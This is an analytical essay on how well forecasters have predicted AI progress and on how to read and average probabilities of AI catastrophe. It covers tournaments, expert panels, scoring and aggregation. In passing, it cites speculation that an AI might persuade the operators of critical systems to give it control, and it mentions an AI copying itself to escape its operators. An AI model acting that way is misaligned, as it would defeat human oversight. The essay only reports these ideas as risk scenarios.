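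Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

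Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change works well in most years, but it would have missed the olympiad result.

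Forecasters have made similar errors about AI in other contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low.

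Forecasters did better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a survey's median forecasts on five tests. The forecasts were about right for AI research tasks and very hard mathematics, fairly close for computer use and programming, and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, the reviewer guessed that the Cybench forecast was too low partly because people didn't extend the existing trend. They had reasoned that the test was hard, which is weak evidence of when AI will pass it.

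### What four misses are worth

It is possible to calculate how strongly the four AI results favour the experts. The usual method compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened. The experts gave olympiad gold 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so this result favours the experts by about 3.7 to 1. If the four results were independent, the ratios in the table would multiply:

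2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who started with no preference between the groups would then be more than 98% sure that the experts had the more accurate view of AI progress.

But the results weren't independent, because they largely share one cause: language models improved faster than either group expected. Counting them separately would be like counting a correct forecast of rain on four neighbouring streets as four good forecasts.

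The ratio falls as the results become more closely connected. In the extreme case, AI would win olympiad gold only in futures where it also achieved the other three results. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of gold alone, and the combined evidence would favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1, making the undecided reader 79% sure. If both groups saw the results as connected to about the same degree, the right ratio is between 3.7 and 65, and probably much closer to 3.7.

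The calculation also treats each group's figure as one person's forecast, but each figure summarises many people's forecasts, and the person in the middle on one question may have been near an extreme on another. Perhaps no superforecaster gave all four probabilities in the table, and some may have given olympiad gold a much higher chance than 2.3%. So even a ratio of 65 to 1 wouldn't be a reason to prefer a particular expert to a particular superforecaster.

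These results are evidence about how fast AI improves, not about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters in the tournament said that if AGI or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070, they would more than quadruple their estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100. That would raise it only to about 1%, still below the 3% that the AI experts gave without any such condition. A superforecaster could therefore admit to being badly wrong about the speed of AI progress and still disagree with the experts about extinction.

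### Forecasts that were too fast

Several of the best-known forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. Early in 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures it had forecast numerically was very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the other predictions were on schedule.

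At 65% of the pace, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months. If the whole scenario slowed by the same amount, it would end around the middle of 2029 instead of late 2027. This estimate is crude because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, and that effect matters least in the first year. The scenario's writers also graded it themselves, though they could have chosen a more flattering number.

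Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, he said this had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, counts it as a miss. Amodei hadn't said in March whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong by a wide margin, but a forecaster who leaves this open can choose the most convenient reading afterwards.

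The same website had judged five predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would reach olympiad gold by 2025. Besides Amodei's, the misses were Hinton's about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The sample is tiny, the site names no author, and it deliberately collects the loudest predictions. Its 20% success rate may be a fair reason to be wary of loud predictions, but it doesn't apply to AI forecasts in general.

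Scorecards like this also favour predictions that are easy to grade. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a set of 2024 essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, notes this about its own grading. Claims with numbers were the easiest to check, while claims about strategy, which may matter more, were harder to mark right or wrong.

Forecast dates for AGI have also moved later at times. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system went from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025. The same crowd decided, after a year of new evidence, that its earlier date had been too soon, though this can't be scored as an error because the question hasn't resolved. Over a longer period, the dates have mostly moved earlier. The Aschenbrenner scorecard puts the typical expert's date at roughly 2060 six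 years ago and roughly 2033 now, though the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which uses a demanding definition, still gives 2050.

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress and sometimes overestimated it, partly depending on what they were forecasting. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which offered cash prizes, underestimated progress on tests. They overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

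This would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that success in the laboratory takes a long time to reach the economy. It would also explain how the tournament participants could be too cautious about exams while Altman was too bold about the workforce. *AI 2027* fits less well because it also predicted some test scores that were too high. Its authors expected fast progress everywhere, while the tournament's superforecasters mostly didn't, so a forecaster's general outlook seems to matter as much as the subject.

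### What has happened to the expert panel's forecasts

The institute's monthly expert panel, LEAP, has been running since 2025, so few of its questions have closed. Some have already been overtaken.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level expected for the end of 2030. The best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%.

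The error looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentage points. A reader pointed out under the institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each solution adds almost seven percentage points, so two or three lucky ones could turn a good forecast into a bad one. The median expert was still wrong, but the size of the error doesn't mean much.

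METR, a testing organisation, estimates the length of software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how high the record on this measure would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, the record had already passed the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

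The panel also forecast when AI would become better than people at forecasting. The test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates for AI beating that group: 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Parity falls short of beating the group, so the question is still open, but all three dates now look too late. The superforecasters' date was the closest, although they had been the most cautious about AI in 2022.

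Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from 2024, and that the two have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores statistically to compare them. Some of the superforecasters who expected AI to pass the test soon had raised similar objections when they made their forecasts. They gave early dates partly because they thought the test favored AI. The objection is sound, though the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

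Contests in which people and machines answer the same questions avoid this problem. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In another contest, a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). Four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

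### Predictions from before the present boom

The history of AI includes many confident predictions about timing. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would match humans, going back to 1950. More than a third of them, whatever year they were made, put the date 15 to 25 years away.

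This pattern suggests that many of the forecasters had no real information about the date. Twenty years is near enough to be exciting, and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone checks. But a forecast of 20 years, repeated for long enough, will eventually be right by chance, and the old failures don't show that today's forecasters are also guessing. Unlike Simon, today's forecasters can point to test scores that rise every few months.

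Armstrong and Sotala's paper is often cited for another, mistaken finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that their data didn't separate the two groups. They had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and they agreed with her correction. The clustering around 20 years doesn't depend on that column.

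### Whether short-run skill carries over

The institute tested whether the tournament's most accurate participants held distinctive views on extinction, which a layperson could adopt if people who forecast 2024 well also forecast 2100 well. It compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

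The sceptics' apparent advantage disappeared once forecasts could be scored against events. An earlier result had seemed to favour them. In 2023 the institute had found that participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, and some readers took that as a sign of better judgment.

A correlation near zero could still hide a real connection. Luck strongly affects anyone's score over 38 questions, especially when several depend on the same surprise. If luck accounted for nine tenths of the variation in scores, and true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with beliefs about catastrophe, the measured correlation would be about 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 169 people. The institute's result therefore rules out little more than a strong and obvious connection.

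Forecasting skill is also likely to fade the further ahead people predict. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which the Hindustan Times article describes, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That is a large advantage, but it was measured within one year, while the extinction forecasts cover most of a century.

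A decade of scores may also be almost no help in judging which of two forecasters better understands the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose Dan thinks a disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and Eve thinks the chance is 2%. Over 75 years, Dan's figure adds up to a 31% chance and Eve's to 78%, but in any single year they both think the disaster almost certainly won't happen. If it doesn't, Dan's Brier score for the year is 0.000025 and Eve's is 0.0004, a difference too small to notice once scores for other questions are included. Even ten years without the disaster are only 1.16 times as likely if Dan is right as if Eve is.

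The habits that help forecasters win short tournaments may also mislead them over longer periods. A forecaster who assumes that next year will resemble this one will usually be right, as the no-change rule was. But the dispute about superintelligence is over whether the usual pattern will break, and forecasters get no practice at predicting a break in years without one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

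Long deadlines may also change how people think. In the tournament, participants who were very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when they can't be embarrassed by the result. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit one that involves no bias. Someone who expects AI to be harmless until it surpasses humans, and lethal afterwards, should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

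Short-run forecasting skill still has some value. Someone who can't estimate next year's test scores has given no reason to trust her on the 2060s, and habits such as checking base rates and changing one's mind should help with forecasts over any time span. The same uncertainty applies to AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November 2026, lists as an open question how far their success on ordinary forecasting questions extends to unusual ones.

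### What the 2030 questions could show

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, so only a yes would help much in judging which group forecast better.

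Even the 9 to 1 ratio is less reliable than it looks, because only five AI experts answered. The median among all the experts who answered, including those from other fields, was 3%, and using that figure would reduce the ratio to 3 to 1. The result also depends on one philosopher's idea of what counts as AGI.

Questions about the economy may be more useful than questions about test scores, because they are closer to what a worker or a pension saver needs to know. The tournament asked about the share of people working or looking for work in rich countries, American spending on computer research, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. AI has done better on tests than the participants expected, and the answers to these questions will help show whether it has also changed the economy more than they expected.

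The questions about catastrophe by 2030 will probably settle little. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by then at 0.01%, and people who worry about the 2040s can accept a safe 2030 without changing their view of the danger.

The institute also plans to check whether the people who forecast 2024 well also forecast 2030 well, and whether those who do well at both hold distinctive views about extinction. That would test skill over eight years, far longer than earlier tournaments did. But participants recorded their views about extinction before ChatGPT existed and haven't updated them in the tournament since. If the best forecasters turn out to have been unworried about AI in October 2022, someone will still have to ask them whether their views have changed.

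## What a stated probability of catastrophe rests on, and what averaging does

Since 2022, researchers have asked new groups of people how likely an AI catastrophe is, usually changing the event or the deadline. The answer is often 10%, which makes the surveys look more alike than they are.

### The numbers in circulation

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Researchers estimated the probability, with no deadline, of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures in which everyone survives but people have lost control for good. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. According to the quartiles in Hanania's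 *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

The missing deadline may matter less than it seems. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that AI Impacts' 2023 survey also asked about the next 100 years only, and the answer was again 5%. Either the researchers thought any AI catastrophe would happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

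The 2022 forecasting tournament asked about extinction separately from smaller catastrophes. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its expert panel, about yet another event. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute asked for one forecast assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. With slow progress, the median expert gave a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

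| Group | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
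| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

The two medians of 10% are probabilities of different events under different conditions. LEAP's event could kill 800 million people and still let humanity recover, while AI Impacts' event needn't kill anyone. LEAP's 10% applies only if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, but AI Impacts' 10% doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

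Some surveys count much smaller disasters as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, and a severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Comparing these estimates with LEAP's 0.08% for the same year would suggest a huge disagreement, but the two groups were asked about disasters of very different sizes.

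### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Even a precisely defined probability needs justification. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that probabilities of AI catastrophe rest only on personal judgement and that governments shouldn't act on them. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. She can count similar past cases, deduce the probability from a theory that she and the sceptic both accept, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

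Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Forecasters have tried several reference classes for extinction by AI, including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. They concede that other forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree, because no event has a single correct reference class. Tetlock, for instance, treated Greece's possible exit from the euro as one of many failed negotiations. But the less an event resembles past cases, the more the estimate depends on which cases the forecaster picks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried participants and the sceptics picked different reference classes and gave very different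 estimates.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of an asteroid catastrophe. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one that large arrives, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable model for AI. Some researchers have estimated when AGI will arrive by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it can't be used to estimate whether people would lose control of AGI.

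That leaves judgement, which the essay describes as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the tournament participants' written reasons. Hardly anyone used a quantitative model for what would happen once powerful AI existed. Some speculated that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give it control, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. An AI expert at the upper quartile gave a probability of extinction at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the lower quartile.

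Their conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They argue that a democratic government that limits people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine, and that a number without a method isn't such a reason. They accept that the same forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. This part of the argument doesn't apply to someone deciding about her own pension, because she owes nobody a justification, but the doubts about where the number came from still apply.

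The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote that "we are clueless", reasons from how widely the predictions vary. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still apply if every expert said 10%, because there would be no past cases or tested theory to base that number on.

In a story that Harford repeats from Véliz's book *Prophecy*, Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer and asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king. Harford concludes that some predictions aren't attempts to predict anything. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect something similar of p(doom), since a high number has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. Listeners also can't easily tell what a speaker means by such a number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%,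 a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Even Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable", added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Whether scores could expose a bad estimate of a rare event

A forecaster with no theory might still point to her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true chance of every event they forecast. Those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always reports the true chance. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower, even if it is one in a million.

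Her habit worsens her Brier score by only about a third of a millionth per question, because it affects one question in a hundred, and on those her forecast is within one percentage point of the true probability. Luck changes scores far more, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

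The figure of a trillion questions depends heavily on the example's set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions were about rare events, a few hundred would be enough. Someone who gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance should expect only about a 5% chance that none of them will happen. A test can therefore expose exaggerated small risks, but only if it is designed to, and there aren't 300 unrelated AI disasters to ask about.

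Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a cautious forecaster leans toward the higher end of her range. But part of the apparent inflation is correct arithmetic. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, her overall probability is the average, about 5%, so that is the honest number to report.

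### Why people use the numbers anyway

Anyone who has to decide acts as if the probability were above or below some level, even if she refuses to name one. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and a voter thinks it worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least half a percentage point. She should support it if she puts the risk at 1% or more and oppose it otherwise. A voter who opposes it because "nobody knows the probability" is acting as if the probability were below 1%. A doctoral researcher in risk assessment, commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Marcus, therefore recommends working out the threshold for a decision before estimating p(doom).

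This reply shows that people can't avoid probabilities altogether, but not that they need precise ones. The voter only has to decide whether her probability is above or below 1%. One of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for very similar policies. Agreeing on a probability doesn't guarantee agreement on policy either. In AI Impacts' survey, where the median estimate was 10%, 34% of the researchers said faster AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower development would, and 29% said the current pace would.

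Another reader commented beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. The essay asserts that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is hard to support if the risk is impossible to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave aside the biases that might make estimates too low, on the grounds that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a good principle for lawmaking, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

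In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus argues that probabilistic forecasts make it possible to track who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and predictions in words. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about forecasting progress, since they want more forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects. They dispute only that being good at those forecasts shows any skill at judging the risk of extinction.

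Structured questions can also provide information that a single probability doesn't. For both 2050 and 2100, LEAP's median expert thought a catastrophe five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. That ratio could be about right even if all the underlying percentages are ten times too high. Readers can also consider the panelists' written reasons without trusting anyone's percentages. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

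Smaller disasters can also be forecast and scored. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031, so some evidence may arrive soon.

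The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Tetlock works on, attempts this with AI forecasters. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Scientists can learn something about large asteroids from small ones because physics connects them, but nobody knows of a similar law for AI disasters. LEAP's forecasters expected smaller AI disasters to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Such disasters might provide little evidence about a superintelligence that resists control.

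### How little a safe decade would settle

Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens would do little to show which forecast is better, for the same reason that ten safe years would hardly help us choose between Dan's forecast and Eve's. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe within ten years a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, ten years without one favour the lower forecast by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should then be only 52% sure that the lower forecast was better.

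If the risk stayed the same in every decade, it would take more than 300 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. The two sides of the 2023 study are much further apart, at 0.12% and 20%, but reaching 2100 unharmed would still favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1 (0.9988/0.80). Before then, people will have to get most of their evidence from other observations, such as whether an AI system that can copy itself to escape its operators does so.

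### Two averages of the same two numbers

If nobody can tell which expert is right, averaging their estimates seems natural. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%.

Many forecasters prefer to average the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They use the *geometric mean*, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A probability of 0.12% gives odds of about 0.0012, and 20% gives 0.25. The geometric mean of those odds is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is 10%, so someone who would act on a risk above 5% would act if they used the ordinary average but not if they averaged the odds.

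The methods also respond to different people.

| Forecasts combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0012% and 20% | 10.0% | 0.17% |
| 0.12% and 40% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

If the sceptic divides her estimate by 100, the arithmetic mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls by a factor of ten. If the worried forecaster doubles his, the arithmetic mean nearly doubles. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and even without one, the result depends heavily on whether a sceptic says 0.1% or 0.001%, probabilities so small that people are bad at telling them apart.

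Whether to use the arithmetic or geometric mean depends on why the forecasters disagree. Suppose one of them understands the situation, the other doesn't, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be the one who does. The listener's probability of catastrophe is then half of 0.12% plus half of 20%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if both forecasters are interpreting the same evidence with errors that multiply, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high.

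The geometric method also has a technical advantage, because it gives the same result whether forecasters update on news before or after their views are averaged. If the news should double everyone's odds, the geometric mean of the odds doubles in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 16.8% and averaging first gives 18.3%.

The 2023 study looks more like a case for the arithmetic mean, because its two groups had different pictures of how the world changes, and neither group's number was a noisy version of the other's. But the 10% comes from giving the two pictures equal weight. A listener who gives the worried group's picture a one-in-ten chance of being right gets 2.1% instead. She still has to decide how much to trust each group, which she had hoped averaging would let her avoid.

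Bates found in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the same choice arises within a single forecaster's calculation. The essay estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and argues that "means are misleading" when the probabilities of the separate steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. In a made-up example, a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each step has an average chance of 50%, which gives a risk of 12.5%. But the risk is below 1% in half of the eight possible combinations, and most of the average comes from the one combination in which all three chances are 90% and the risk is 73%.

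Bates prefers to describe the whole spread, and concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That is useful for deciding whether to pay for research, since learning which combination is real could change a great deal. But for someone who has to decide before the research is done, the risk is 12.5%. In the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, its author defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but agreed that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

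### What combining forecasts improves

Most surveys report the median, or middle answer. It doesn't depend on how far the highest and lowest answers are from the rest, which is why AI Impacts' median was 10% when its mean was above 18%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking medians improved accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament by about one standard deviation. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the participants to roughly the top sixth, and it is more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. For questions of that kind, combining people's answers helped far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

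Some gain of this sort is automatic. If there is no catastrophe, the earlier forecasts of 0.12% and 20% have an average Brier score of 0.020, while their arithmetic mean scores 0.010 (lower is better). If there is a catastrophe, the scores are 0.819 and 0.809. The mean forecast does better than the two forecasters do on average in either case, even if both were guessing. Beating the typical participant therefore doesn't show that an average is close to the truth.

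A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers were. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from differences between experts rather than from each expert's own uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the panel's 2025 forecast of whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 30% or lower, and a quarter put it at 81% or higher. Someone who reads only the median for such a question won't know that many of the experts would reject it.

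For averaging to bring a group closer to the truth, its members' errors must differ, so that some of them cancel. Statisticians can express how much repetition a group contains. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, then n members are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

members whose errors are unrelated. AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580 researchers. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about ten independent people, and with a correlation of 0.5 only two. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring people's errors about extinction requires knowing the right answer.

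### Followers and independent witnesses

*Independence* is the degree to which experts reached their views separately. Goldman explains its importance with a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Suppose the guru accepts 80% of the true claims he considers and 20% of the false ones. His accepting a claim then favours its truth by 4 to 1. If ten equally reliable people judged the claim separately and all accepted it, the evidence would favour it by more than a million to one. If ten followers repeat what the guru said, the evidence stays at 4 to 1, because they would have repeated it whether or not it was true.

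In Goldman's account, agreement between experts can add evidence even if they have talked to each other. If a follower always agrees with the guru when the guru is right but objects half the time when the guru is wrong, the follower's agreement doubles the strength of the evidence, from 4:1 to 8:1. A novice who counts how many experts agree therefore needs to know how often those experts would have objected to a mistake.

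The philosopher David Coady replied that even people who follow an expert completely can add evidence, because they chose whom to follow. If the doctors at a hospital all send their own families to one surgeon, a patient has good reason to trust her, even if none of those doctors would question what she says about an operation. Their choice is evidence about her skill, and so indirectly about her claims. Coady is right about the surgeon, provided the doctors are good at recognising skilled surgeons and each chose her independently. If ten doctors all took one colleague's advice, their choices add little evidence beyond that colleague's opinion.

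A young researcher might adopt Hinton's view of extinction because she respects him. She can judge his work on neural networks, so her respect is evidence that he understands them. It is weaker evidence that he understands how a superintelligence would behave, because she has had no chance to check that. If she admires him because her supervisor does, a survey that includes both of them will count some of the same judgement twice.

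People can also share an error without following anyone. Two researchers who have never met may both have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as students, joined the field because they thought AI would change the world, and spent years among colleagues who thought the same. Narayanan and Kapoor believe such shared backgrounds push up estimates among AI researchers, and also among forecasters, many of whom belong to circles where worry about extinction is common.

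Researchers' predictions also seem to vary with their employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may have seen systems that outsiders hadn't, in which case their view deserves extra weight. Or the companies may attract people who already expect explosive growth, in which case a hundred of their employees should count for much less than a hundred independent opinions. Both explanations could be true, and the interviews can't settle the question.

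Language models' estimates are an extreme case of repetition without evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question, and the median answer was 10%. The paper warns that these are "not independent judgments", because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Someone who asks several chatbots may therefore get the same survey's results each time.

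Published medians can influence people in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts. If the tournament were repeated, the easiest way to do that would be to adjust the 2022 medians slightly. The forecasts would then probably be closer together than before, and a reader could easily mistake the agreement for growing knowledge.

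### Who gets onto the panel

An average also depends on whom the organisers ask. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. Inviting more philosophers would have raised the average even if every individual estimate had stayed the same.

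People who choose to attend an event can differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the event began. Their median answer was between 40 and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years, but people who attend an event about extinction are also likely to have been worried already.

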